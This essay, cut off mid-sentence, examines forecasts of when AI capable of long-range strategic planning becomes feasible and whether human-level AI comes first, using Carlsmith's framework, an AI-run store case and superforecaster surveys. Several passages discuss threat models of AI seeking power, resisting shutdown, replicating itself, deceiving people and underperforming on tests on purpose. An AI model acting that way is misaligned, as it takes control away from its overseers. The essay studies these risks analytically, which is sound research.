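# When AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning will become feasible, and whether human-level AI comes first

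## Human-level AI, agents and plans

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to predict when machines will match people. Some give two dates. One is for AI that matches educated people at reading, writing, answering questions and other short mental tasks. The other is for AI that can make a strategic plan, based on an accurate picture of power in the world, and carry it out over months or years. The two dates could be decades apart or almost the same, and forecasters disagree even about which comes first.

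Writing a business plan is different from carrying it out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a program that receives the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" and writes the rest. The program's work ends when the plan is written. Someone who runs the business for two years has to order stock that may not sell for months, notice months later that an early decision was wrong, and deal with customers and rivals doing things the plan didn't cover.

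Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has been testing the second job in public. It began with a vending machine at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and moved on to whole shops and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. One of the shops, Andon Market in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI system called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its role to a chief executive's.

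Luna could do most of the individual tasks in a business plan. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that in the first two weeks it advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but also muddled staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local site SFGate who found that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 after five months. Luna's handling of a late employee is more telling than the loss of money. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and for months issued warnings and arranged training for a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy, Stan reports. One of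 the founders, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, said that Luna could do all the tasks individually but that "a strategic element" might be missing.

This is only one shop, so it proves little about AI in general. Plenty of human shopkeepers lose money in their first half-year, the fees for running the model far exceed the shop's revenue, and people still approve Luna's decisions. The founders plan to switch to better models as companies release them. But the shop shows that a system can do the individual parts of a job well and still coordinate them poorly over five months.

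### Models, training, agents and scaffolds

Luna runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text that could plausibly follow. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. In the first and largest phase of training, the model learns by imitation. It receives a passage from a book or a web page and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word the human author actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The software adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a vast body of text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Carlsmith had in mind in 2021, learned this way.

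A model trained like this has read a great many business plans. It has never received a better score because a plan worked.

Reinforcement learning can supply that kind of score. The system tries something, a person or a program grades the result, and the training software makes the actions that led to high grades more likely. The grade may come after a single answer or after a long string of actions, for instance when a finished program passes or fails its tests. Developers now rely heavily on such methods after the imitation phase, in what is called "post-training". The International AI Safety Report for 2026 attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training, according to its key findings as reproduced in the law-blog post *AI Safety* (2026).

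An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions, but definitions differ in how much planning they require. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to achieve goals" with little or no human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) refers only to systems that act in the world with limited oversight, and adds that agents have become more reliable but still make basic errors. Under the looser definition, both Luna and a program that books a restaurant table are agents, so calling a system an agent doesn't indicate how far ahead it can plan.

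A language model becomes an agent mostly through a scaffold, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model. The scaffold puts a goal and a list of tools into the model's input, and the model produces text that names an action, such as "send this email" or "run this search". The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the job is done or someone stops it. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the scaffold also stores notes outside the model and retrieves them when a later step needs them. Luna's attendance policy seems to have sat in this kind of storage while nothing prompted a search for it.

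A model can behave differently inside a scaffold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. Testing a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about an agent built on the same model, and a claim about what a model can do over a month needs to specify the scaffold, the tools and the amount of human help.

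### The milestones that forecasts mix up

"Human-level AI" has no settled meaning, and Carlsmith distinguishes three uses. The term can mean one system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person. It can also mean one system that can do anything a given person can do, which leaves open whether that person is average or the best in the field. Finally, it can mean a state of technology in which machines, taken together, do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers this last definition, which thousands of specialized programs could meet together, but which depends on cost as well as ability.

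The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is also used inconsistently. Some writers use it as another name for human-level AI, while others mean the ability to learn new tasks as people do. Carlsmith objects that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI confuses learning a task with performing it. For example, a system might run a store well because its training covered thousands of stores, yet be unable to learn from a bad quarter.

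*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the policy research organization RAND, has a longer inventory. The table draws on that inventory and on Carlsmith's footnotes, and adds human-level language AI, the first of this report's two milestones.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
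| Human-level language AI | AI matches educated people at reading, writing, answering and short tasks, whether or not it can pursue long plans | Usage here |
| AGI as economic output | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level | OpenAI's charter, in Sarma and colleagues |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Expert surveys, in Sarma and colleagues |
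| AGI as breadth of mind | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory | Hendrycks and colleagues, in Sarma and colleagues |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | AI sets and pursues complex goals in many fields without people specifying the methods | Sarma and colleagues |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Karnofsky, in Carlsmith |
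| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest | Bostrom, in Carlsmith |

Most of these milestones are defined by what a system can do, but transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A modest system that every firm adopts might therefore qualify when a far more capable one that its developer never releases would not. Carlsmith avoids the term because a transformation of that size is the outcome he wants to predict, so he needs a separate way to describe the systems that might cause it.

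The wording slips even within one document. Sarma and colleagues gloss high-level machine intelligence in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in their second chapter as machines that do most professions about as well as a typical human. Those are very different bars. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the human authors checked it, so the original surveys are the safer guide to what respondents were answering.)

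The definition of AGI based on breadth of cognitive ability comes closest to explaining Luna's trouble. According to RAND, GPT-4 scored 27 percent on the ten-area test and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with critical weakness in long-term memory. Developers have since replaced both models, so the scores are dated. Still, a total score can rise a long way while long-term memory, which a two-year project requires, stays poor.

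### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who gives a single year is usually summarizing a range of probabilities. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 while one gives a 5 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 25 percent (these figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented). For anyone preparing for an early arrival, the 2030 probabilities matter more than the median. That is one reason to prefer the other common form of forecast, which gives the probability of arrival by a fixed year. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live until then.

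Other forecasts are conditional: they give the chance of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Carlsmith builds his argument for catastrophe in this way, as six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The rule for combining two of them is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a system has a 60 percent chance of becoming feasible by a certain year, and there is a 50 percent chance of strong incentives to build it if it is feasible, the chance of both is 30 percent. Similarly, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2060 if it does. The chance of AGI by 2060 is then 35 percent, so the forecaster's unconditional median is well after the conditional median of 2060.

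Subtracting one median arrival date from another can give the wrong median wait, so forecasters have to be asked about the wait directly. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Human-level language AI arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and AI that can carry out long strategic plans follows in 2040, 2033 or 2046 respectively. The median dates are 2032 and 2040, which are eight years apart, but the wait is one year in two of the three futures, so the median wait is one year.

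The way a question is framed also affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need a rule for deciding when a question has come true. That rule usually describes something narrower than AGI, and narrower targets tend to be reached sooner. Past forecasts are little help in deciding whom to trust. Sarma and colleagues point out that today's experts have no track record on AGI in particular. They also cite an analysis of older predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked.

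Finally, a forecast's date depends on which event it refers to. A system is feasible when it is technically possible and affordable to build, but developers may build it later or never, and may keep it in the laboratory if they do. Carlsmith treats these stages separately. His first premise concerns feasibility, his second concerns the incentives to build and deploy the systems, and only his fourth assumes that anyone has deployed them. Sarma and colleagues start after feasibility, with the first system that has the capability, followed by its use in widely used products and then by measurable effects on society. On their account, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay between stages is hard to estimate from history. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories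 first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

### Why planning gets its own date

The main argument that AI might try to take power from people applies only to systems that plan and understand what power is for. Carlsmith argues that money, computing capacity and the freedom to keep running help with almost any objective, so a system that chooses actions by their expected results has a reason to acquire them if it understands the world well enough to see what they would bring. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Even an excellent translation program has no such reason to seek power. Carlsmith compares the danger from power-seeking systems to an opponent, and the danger from other systems to a nuclear spill, which is hard to clean up but does not work against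 the people cleaning it. Long-range planning raises the stakes because gaining power often means giving something up now for a later benefit. A date for AGI does not tell us when this danger begins, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a system could meet an economic definition of AGI without pursuing goals autonomously. They also warn that AI well short of general intelligence could do serious harm in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion, so AI could be dangerous even if long-range planning arrives late.

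## What counts as a strategic planner

Forecasters need to agree on what a strategic planner is before they can predict when one will arrive. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system is the best place to start, because he tried it out on real programs and listed what it leaves out, including how far ahead the system plans.

### The three properties of an APS system

Carlsmith defines a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. The system doesn't have to be good at all of them, so it can fall well short of AGI, but it has to automate its tasks almost completely. A program that ran a corner shop for ten years about as well as an ordinary owner would be an impressive planner but wouldn't qualify.

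Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, partly because the skills that bring power change as technology spreads. A program that writes persuasive advertisements gives its owner less advantage once every rival has one. He deliberately made the standard broad so that every dangerous system would meet it, and accepted that some fairly harmless systems would too. He doubts that any threshold includes all the dangerous systems and no others.

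A system has the second property, "agentic planning", if it uses a model of the world to predict what its possible actions would lead to, picks the actions whose results score well against its objectives, and carries them out. Carlsmith's standard examples are of humans, such as someone planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

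People argue about whether even humans work like this. Carlsmith avoids the argument by requiring only that a system come close enough to planning that describing it as a planner predicts its behaviour. Suppose a traveller has bought a ticket to San Francisco. Anyone who knows her objective can predict that she will set an early alarm and that she will look for another flight if the airline cancels hers. The second prediction is the better test, because a mere habit of going to the airport would not lead her to rebook. The standard does not depend on how a system works internally, so a neural network, a hand-written search program and a human brain could all meet it.

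A planner has "strategic awareness", the third property, if its models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether those models would let the system answer, about as well as a person could, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use the same models when it plans. A chatbot may be able to explain why a company would want more computers, but this counts as strategic awareness only if the knowledge affects the plans the chatbot itself makes and carries out.

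### How real programs fare

The table gives Carlsmith's verdicts from 2021. He says that AlphaGo and self-driving cars lack awareness, and the same reasoning applies to the other board-game programs.

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, which play games | Yes | No, because their models cover only the game |
| Self-driving cars | Yes, in various cases | Probably not |
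| AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft | Unclear | No verdict |
| Thermostats | No | No, since only planners can have it |
| A GPT-3-like system that only writes out a business plan | No | No, since it does no planning that its knowledge could inform |

AlphaGo is a planner in the full sense. It considers possible moves, estimates where they lead and plays the one with the best prospects. An observer who barely understands Go can predict that it will defend a group of stones if losing them would lose the game. MuZero also learns its own model of each game and uses it to plan. But nothing in AlphaGo's model corresponds to a computer, an off switch or a human being. AlphaGo also lacks advanced capability, because mastery of Go brings little power.

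Acting in the physical world does not by itself make a system a strategic planner. Carlsmith understands self-driving cars to combine a route planner, which works from a fairly bare map, with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Such a car can cross a continent without any model of what its owner, its manufacturer or the police could do to it.

AlphaStar is a harder case. It follows complex and flexible strategies, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it represents the distant consequences of its moves and acts because of them. After enough practice, a program might respond well to each situation out of something more like habit, and its matches would look much the same to an observer. A thermostat is easier to rule out. If someone opens a window in January, it will run the heating all day because it has no model that includes windows. People still casually say that a thermostat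 is "trying" to keep a house warm, which is one reason Carlsmith prefers to talk about planning.

The system that writes a business plan fails for a less obvious reason. Its plan may be excellent, with good judgments about customers and rivals, but the system did not choose the words in order to make a business succeed. Suppose people who write business plans usually make a particular mistake that tends to bankrupt the firm. A system that imitates them would repeat the mistake, whereas a planner that knew about it and aimed to keep the firm in business would leave it out. To predict the system's output, we need to know what people tend to write, and the supposed objective of running a good business doesn't help.

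This verdict is narrower than it may seem. Carlsmith allows that a system which can only answer questions might be a planner, so the plan-writer's lack of hands or a bank account isn't what disqualifies it. He also allows that a large text predictor might do some planning inside while it chooses its words, and observers could not settle this by reading the text. And a scaffold can change the answer, because the model and the software around it may together be close enough to a planner even if the model alone is not. (The tests of current agents come later.)

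### The condition that Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith explicitly avoids several assumptions about APS systems. Such a system's objectives can be short-term, complicated, or different from one situation to the next, and it need not maximize any mathematical function. It can plan on some occasions and act on reflex on others. It can work in episodes, with no objective until somebody gives it the next task. It doesn't have to keep learning after training or be able to modify itself. Several programs that don't plan individually could together make up a planner. There also doesn't have to be an easy way to tell whether a given system is planning.

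So a system could meet the whole definition without planning far ahead. Imagine a program that breaks into computer networks better than any human hacker. It plans each break-in, adapts when a defender responds, and understands how gaining control of an administrator's account or having its own server shut down would affect the job. It finishes within hours and has no further objectives. This program is an APS system, even though it may never have made a decision whose results lay more than a few hours ahead and might be very bad at tasks that take months.

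To count as a long-range strategic planner, an APS system must therefore also be able to choose and carry out plans whose results lie months or years ahead. Choosing such a plan means doing something today because of its expected effect next year, often accepting a loss in the meantime. Carrying it out means continuing to act on the plan, noticing without human help when events have made it outdated, and changing it. The long-term goal can come from an instruction, so the system doesn't need goals of its own that last beyond the task.

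The extra condition leaves out some dangerous systems. Carlsmith discusses long-term objectives separately, when he asks whether developers could make AI safer by building "myopic" systems, which care only about the near future. He thinks this might help, because such systems have less reason to behave well now in order to gain power later, or to keep power after they have used it. But a very capable myopic system can still do a lot of harm in a short time. He also expects customers to want systems with long-term objectives, because people have factories, companies and scientific experiments to run over years.

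Later writers have sometimes restored the missing condition without saying so. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites Carlsmith's work and gives a simplified version of the argument about power-seeking, in which some systems pursue goals "consistently over long time periods". It also replaces his strategic awareness with "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both without understanding what power is good for. Forecasts for Hadshar's systems and Carlsmith's could therefore differ by years even if the forecasters agreed about the technology. Carlsmith's own estimate of 65 percent by 2070 is for APS systems, so it would count the afternoon hacker.

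### Four meanings of "long-range"

Even with the condition stated, people use "long-range" to mean at least four different things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

A "long horizon" often means that a task has many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to finish it. By this measure a StarCraft match has a very long horizon because it takes thousands of actions, even though it usually lasts less than half an hour and nothing carries over to the next one. Carlsmith presumably uses this sense when describing AlphaStar's strategies as running over "long time horizons".

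A second meaning is working time, or how long a skilled person would need for the job. Chen and colleagues use "autonomy time" for the longest task, measured this way, that an agent can complete at a fixed success rate. This is the same as the agent's time horizon. A task can be long in this sense without requiring the agent to look ahead. Translating two thousand unrelated letters would take a human translator months, but a program can translate them all in parallel, in one step each, and a reader can check any of them the same day.

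Delay is a separate measure of how long it takes before anyone can tell whether a decision was right. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an online AI textbook, defines an agent's planning horizon as how far it looks into the future when deciding what to do. It suggests that a dog plausibly doesn't act for goals a few months away, while a person may work hard now to get a holiday next year. But it counts the horizon in stages, and a stage can last a long time. In one example, a doctor plans for a test and then a treatment, which makes two stages. If the treatment takes a year to work, the doctor has made two decisions in perhaps an hour of working time, but the result is still a year away.

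Finally, a goal can persist from one task to the next. An assistant program might keep its user's Fridays free for three years, but each meeting request takes it one step and a few seconds, and anyone can see at once whether it responded correctly. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a system can remember a user's preferences for a long time without ever facing a long task.

They also distinguish all of this from "long context", the amount of text that a model can attend to at once. A scaffold can take a model with a short context through a long task by summarizing as it goes, though the summaries may leave out something important. And a model can have a very large context but still start each session with no information from the previous one. A company that announces a larger context window has therefore not shown that its model can follow a longer plan.

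For a strategic planner, delay matters most. The system has to make choices now for the sake of results it won't see for months. This usually takes many steps, because a year-long plan needs corrections along the way. Over those steps, the system needs what Chen and colleagues call "coherence", which means its actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Luna's forgotten attendance policy was a failure of coherence. The goal has to last as long as the plan, but need not outlast it. Working time is the easiest of the four to measure, but it is weak evidence when a long task is made up of short ones, as with the translated letters.

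### Two definitions that include length

In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) express concern about "long-term planning agents". They argue that such agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not developers built them with reinforcement learning. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes these agents as advanced systems "capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods". This is close to a strategic planner, but the description includes no number of months and no requirement that the agents beat the best humans at anything.

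Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. A regulator would have to decide both what counts as long-term and what counts as sufficiently capable. Cohen and colleagues prefer a ban to a safety test because they think testing is unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies. As CHAI explains, testers may have to give a system the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. This difficulty is less of an obstacle to forecasting when such agents will be feasible, because it is easier to test whether a system can carry out a two-year plan than whether it would act against its owners while doing so.

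OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "long-range autonomy" by the harm a model could cause. A model has it if it can carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions that is enough to bring about one of the serious threats the company tracks. The framework's example is a cyberattack, including any deception of people that the attack requires. The required length of the sequence therefore depends on the attack. If a serious attack takes two days, a model that can work on its own for two days has long-range autonomy, and the afternoon hacker might have it too.

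That definition doesn't include an understanding of power. The closest other entry on the list is "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers an AI's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A strategic planner might well have both abilities, but OpenAI has no single entry for the combination.

The framework also doesn't define a level of long-range autonomy that a model could officially reach. OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds only for its tracked categories, which in 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A tracked risk has to be measurable, among other things. OpenAI put long-range autonomy on a second list of "research categories" because it considered its account of how the harm would come about not yet mature enough. The practical consequence at that stage was modest. If a model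 reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, the company requires a report on its safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

The wording may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for "loss of control", but it has no category called long-range autonomy.

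### Whether a matter of degree can have a date

Planning and awareness come in degrees, so there may be no exact date when the first strategic planner appears. Carlsmith treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree, and he puts similarity to human planning on a spectrum with many dimensions. One of the people Hadshar interviewed thought that the systems of 2023 were "not goal-directed enough" to show real power-seeking, which assumes that a system can be more or less goal-directed.

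Deciding what counts as a strategic planner is harder when there are several scales, because a system can rank high on one and low on another. One system might understand power as well as a government minister does but lose track of its own plan within a week, while another might run a factory for years without understanding that people could shut it down. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the systems of 2035 and still disagree about whether any of them was a strategic planner.

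An ability that grows gradually can still cross a stated threshold on a particular date, just as a growing child passes 150 centimetres on a particular day. Skill at hacking also comes in degrees, but in 2025 OpenAI defined a Critical level of cyber capability. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra. It declared the threshold met 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

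I think the reply succeeds, but it has a price.

OpenAI took 25 days to reach a decision about its own model, Astra, which may have had the ability for some time before that. Under the 2025 framework, the final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better scaffold may bring out more, and it lists deliberate underperformance on tests as a risk to study. Dates based on tests will therefore tend to be late. A threshold is also useful to forecasters only if it stays fixed in the meantime.

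A comparable threshold for strategic planners would have to specify the job, the length of the plan, the success rate and the amount of human help. For example, a system might have to run a new company for two years, with only a budget and a goal, and do better than the best human managers in at least half of its attempts. A real-world test would take two years, so strategic planners would have been feasible for at least that long by the time a system passed. A simulation could give a convincing answer sooner.

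How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the length of plan that systems can carry out doubles at regular intervals. Raising the threshold from one length to another then delays the date by

delay = doubling time × log₂(new length ÷ old length).

Going from one-month plans to two-year plans is a 24-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the stricter threshold comes about a year and a half later. If each takes two years, it comes about nine years later, and two forecasters with identical expectations about AI could publish dates nine years apart. (The doubling times are only for illustration.)

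## How the definitions decide which date comes first

Changing the threshold for a milestone can shift its date by years. Definitions can also determine which of two milestones comes first, regardless of the evidence, when one milestone includes the other. Some definitions of AGI, though not all, include strategic planning, and AGI under those definitions cannot arrive before AI is capable of strategic planning.

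### If AGI can run a company

Beckstead gave an unusually concrete definition of AGI in September 2022, when he worked at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that was offering prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. He asked readers to imagine that for any human who can do any job, some program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. Such programs would staff entire companies, including their management.

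Someone in such a company has to decide whether to start building a factory that will open in three years, and what to do if a larger rival buys up its suppliers. Programs that did those jobs as well as the best human executives would be strategic planners or very close to it. An APS system has to beat the best humans at something, and these programs might only equal them, but the difference hardly matters. Different programs could do different jobs, since Carlsmith allows several programs to make up one planner.

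So AGI in this sense can't exist until strategic planners are feasible. For any year t,

P(planners feasible by t) ≥ P(AGI exists by t).

Under this definition, a forecaster who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2045 must give strategic planners at least an even chance by then. Her median date for planners can't be later than her median date for AGI. Forecasting AGI in 2040 and strategic planners in 2060 is therefore a contradiction, whatever researchers discover about how neural networks learn. Evidence that planning is hard still counts, but it delays both dates, because AGI can't arrive before strategic planners do.

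Small changes in wording undo this. Beckstead also counted any AI that would transform the world as profoundly as those $25-an-hour programs, even if it couldn't do every job. He thought AI that automated scientific and technological progress would probably qualify. AI scientists working under human directors might then count as AGI even if none of them could plan strategically. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that ran a smaller contest after FTX collapsed, defined AGI as AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. The word "strategically" seems to make planning a requirement, but "nearly all" could remove that requirement if long-range strategy turned out to be one of the exceptions.

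The table applies the same test to several meanings of "AGI" and "human-level".

| What the AI has to do | Must strategic planners already be feasible? |
|---|---|
| Any job that any human can do, for $25 an hour or less (Beckstead's main description) | Yes |
| Roughly any task, better and more cheaply than human workers (Carlsmith's preferred sense of "human-level AI") | Yes, unless long-range strategy is an exception |
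| Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks (Open Philanthropy) | Yes, with the same proviso |
| Transform the world as much as the $25-an-hour programs would (Beckstead's looser test) | No |
| Most professions, about as well as a typical person | No |
| Reading, writing, answering questions and short tasks | No |

The fifth row is easy to get wrong because a machine that matched typical managers would plan months ahead, as they do, but might not be an APS system. It wouldn't be one unless it beat the best humans at something that brings power.

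### If "human-level" means good with language

An AI system could have human-level language ability without being a strategic planner, or the reverse, so the definitions don't determine which will come first. Carlsmith's business-plan writer, for example, could meet the language standard without planning anything.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to human-level language AI by 2035 and a 30 percent chance to feasible strategic planners by the same year. Her forecasts are consistent, and together they imply at least a 60 percent chance that in 2035 human-level language AI will exist but strategic planners won't yet be feasible. Whether she is right depends on how systems learn to plan, how much they have already learned from text, and how well they do on tests.

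The definitions even allow APS systems to arrive before human-level AI. The tasks at which an APS system beats the best humans don't have to include persuasion or anything else that needs good prose. A program that spent two years working its way into a country's computer networks could qualify even if it wrote no better than a ten-year-old. This order seems very unlikely now that developers build most general-purpose agents on language models, though it would have seemed less strange when the best-known AI systems played Go.

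### Carlsmith's 65 percent

Carlsmith estimated about a 65 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible before 2070. That estimate and the others below are more than three years old, and forecasters have since mostly moved their dates earlier.

Carlsmith counts AGI and human-level AI among the "stronger conditions" that an APS system doesn't have to meet. His 65 percent is therefore for an easier target than AGI, and his probability for AGI by 2070 could be much lower. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, presents the 65 percent as the chance that it will become possible to build "Carlsmith's version of AGI". Anyone who compares that figure with a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense will think he expects faster progress than he does.

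Carlsmith spent little time on the estimate, which grew partly out of other research at Open Philanthropy, where he worked. He set three data points beside it, and none of them is a forecast of APS systems:

- Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave more than 65 percent to transformative AI by 2070.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in April 2021, gave a median of 54 percent to parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.
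- AI experts in 2017 gave a median of more than 30 percent or more than 50 percent, depending on the question's wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only 3 or 10 percent to the "full automation of labor" by the same year.

If a milestone includes APS systems, they must be at least as likely as the milestone by any given date. Machines that do every task better than people must also do the tasks that confer power better, so an expert who gives such machines a 50 percent chance by 2066 should give APS systems at least 50 percent by then. Full automation of labour ought to include APS systems too, but it sets a floor of only 3 or 10 percent, which is too low to be of much use. Carlsmith noticed the inconsistency between the experts' forecasts and didn't want readers to give them much weight. Cotra's figure sets no strict floor, because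 software that doesn't plan strategically might transform the economy.

He could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but thought anything under about 10 percent would be "weirdly confident". His estimate implies a probability of at most 65 percent for strategic planners, because it also covers APS systems that can't plan far ahead.

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's draft gave widely differing public estimates for the same question. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave 10 percent. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 25 percent and Ben Garfinkel 30 percent, and both thought Carlsmith expected these systems too soon. Christian Tarsney gave 55 percent, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda 65 percent, Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad 75 percent, Daniel Kokotajlo 77 percent, Nate Soares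 85 percent, and an anonymous software engineer 90 percent. An anonymous computer scientist gave an answer that could mean either more than 99 percent or more than 0.99 percent. The median of the twelve estimates is 70 percent on the first reading and 65 percent on the second.

Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. He put about 77 percent of his probability on a date by 2070 and the other 23 percent on later or never. Thorstad gave almost the same probability for 2070, but Kokotajlo put the overall chance of catastrophe at 65 percent and Thorstad put it at 0.00002 percent.

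### Twenty-one superforecasters

The largest set of answers came from Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave a probability for each of his premises. Good Judgment also asked them whether AGI would exist by the start of 2043, 2070 and 2100.

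In September 2022, 21 of them answered Carlsmith's questions alone. Their probabilities for feasible APS systems by 2070 ran from 5 percent to 91.5 percent. The median of 67.5 percent was very close to Carlsmith's own figure, but they were split, with seven giving 35 percent or less and fourteen giving 60 percent or more. The ten whom Good Judgment labelled AI experts also disagreed widely, with answers from 9 to 91.5 percent. Their median was 75 percent, compared with 60 percent for the other eleven.

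Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters, joined by other superforecasters, could challenge one another and revise their answers. After a final round in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
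| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
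| All six are true | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AGI exists by 2043 | – | – | 12% |
| AGI exists by 2070 | – | – | 40% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | – | – | 60% |

The probability for each premise is conditional on the ones above it. The group also gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control of AGI would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200, assuming AGI existed by 2070.

It's hard to tell why the figure for APS systems rose from 67.5 to 80 percent, because in the meantime the forecasters had argued with one another, new people had joined, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

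The AGI figures were typical of superforecasters at the time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave about a 21 percent chance in October 2022 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. A straight line between Good Judgment's figures for 2043 and 2070 gives about 19 percent for 2050. Metaculus users expected AGI much sooner, but their median dates on the same day differed by twelve years depending on the definition, with 2040 for a strict definition of AGI and 2028 for a weaker one.

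### What follows from 80 percent and 40 percent

The superforecasters' two figures for 2070 have a surprising consequence for anyone who accepts both:

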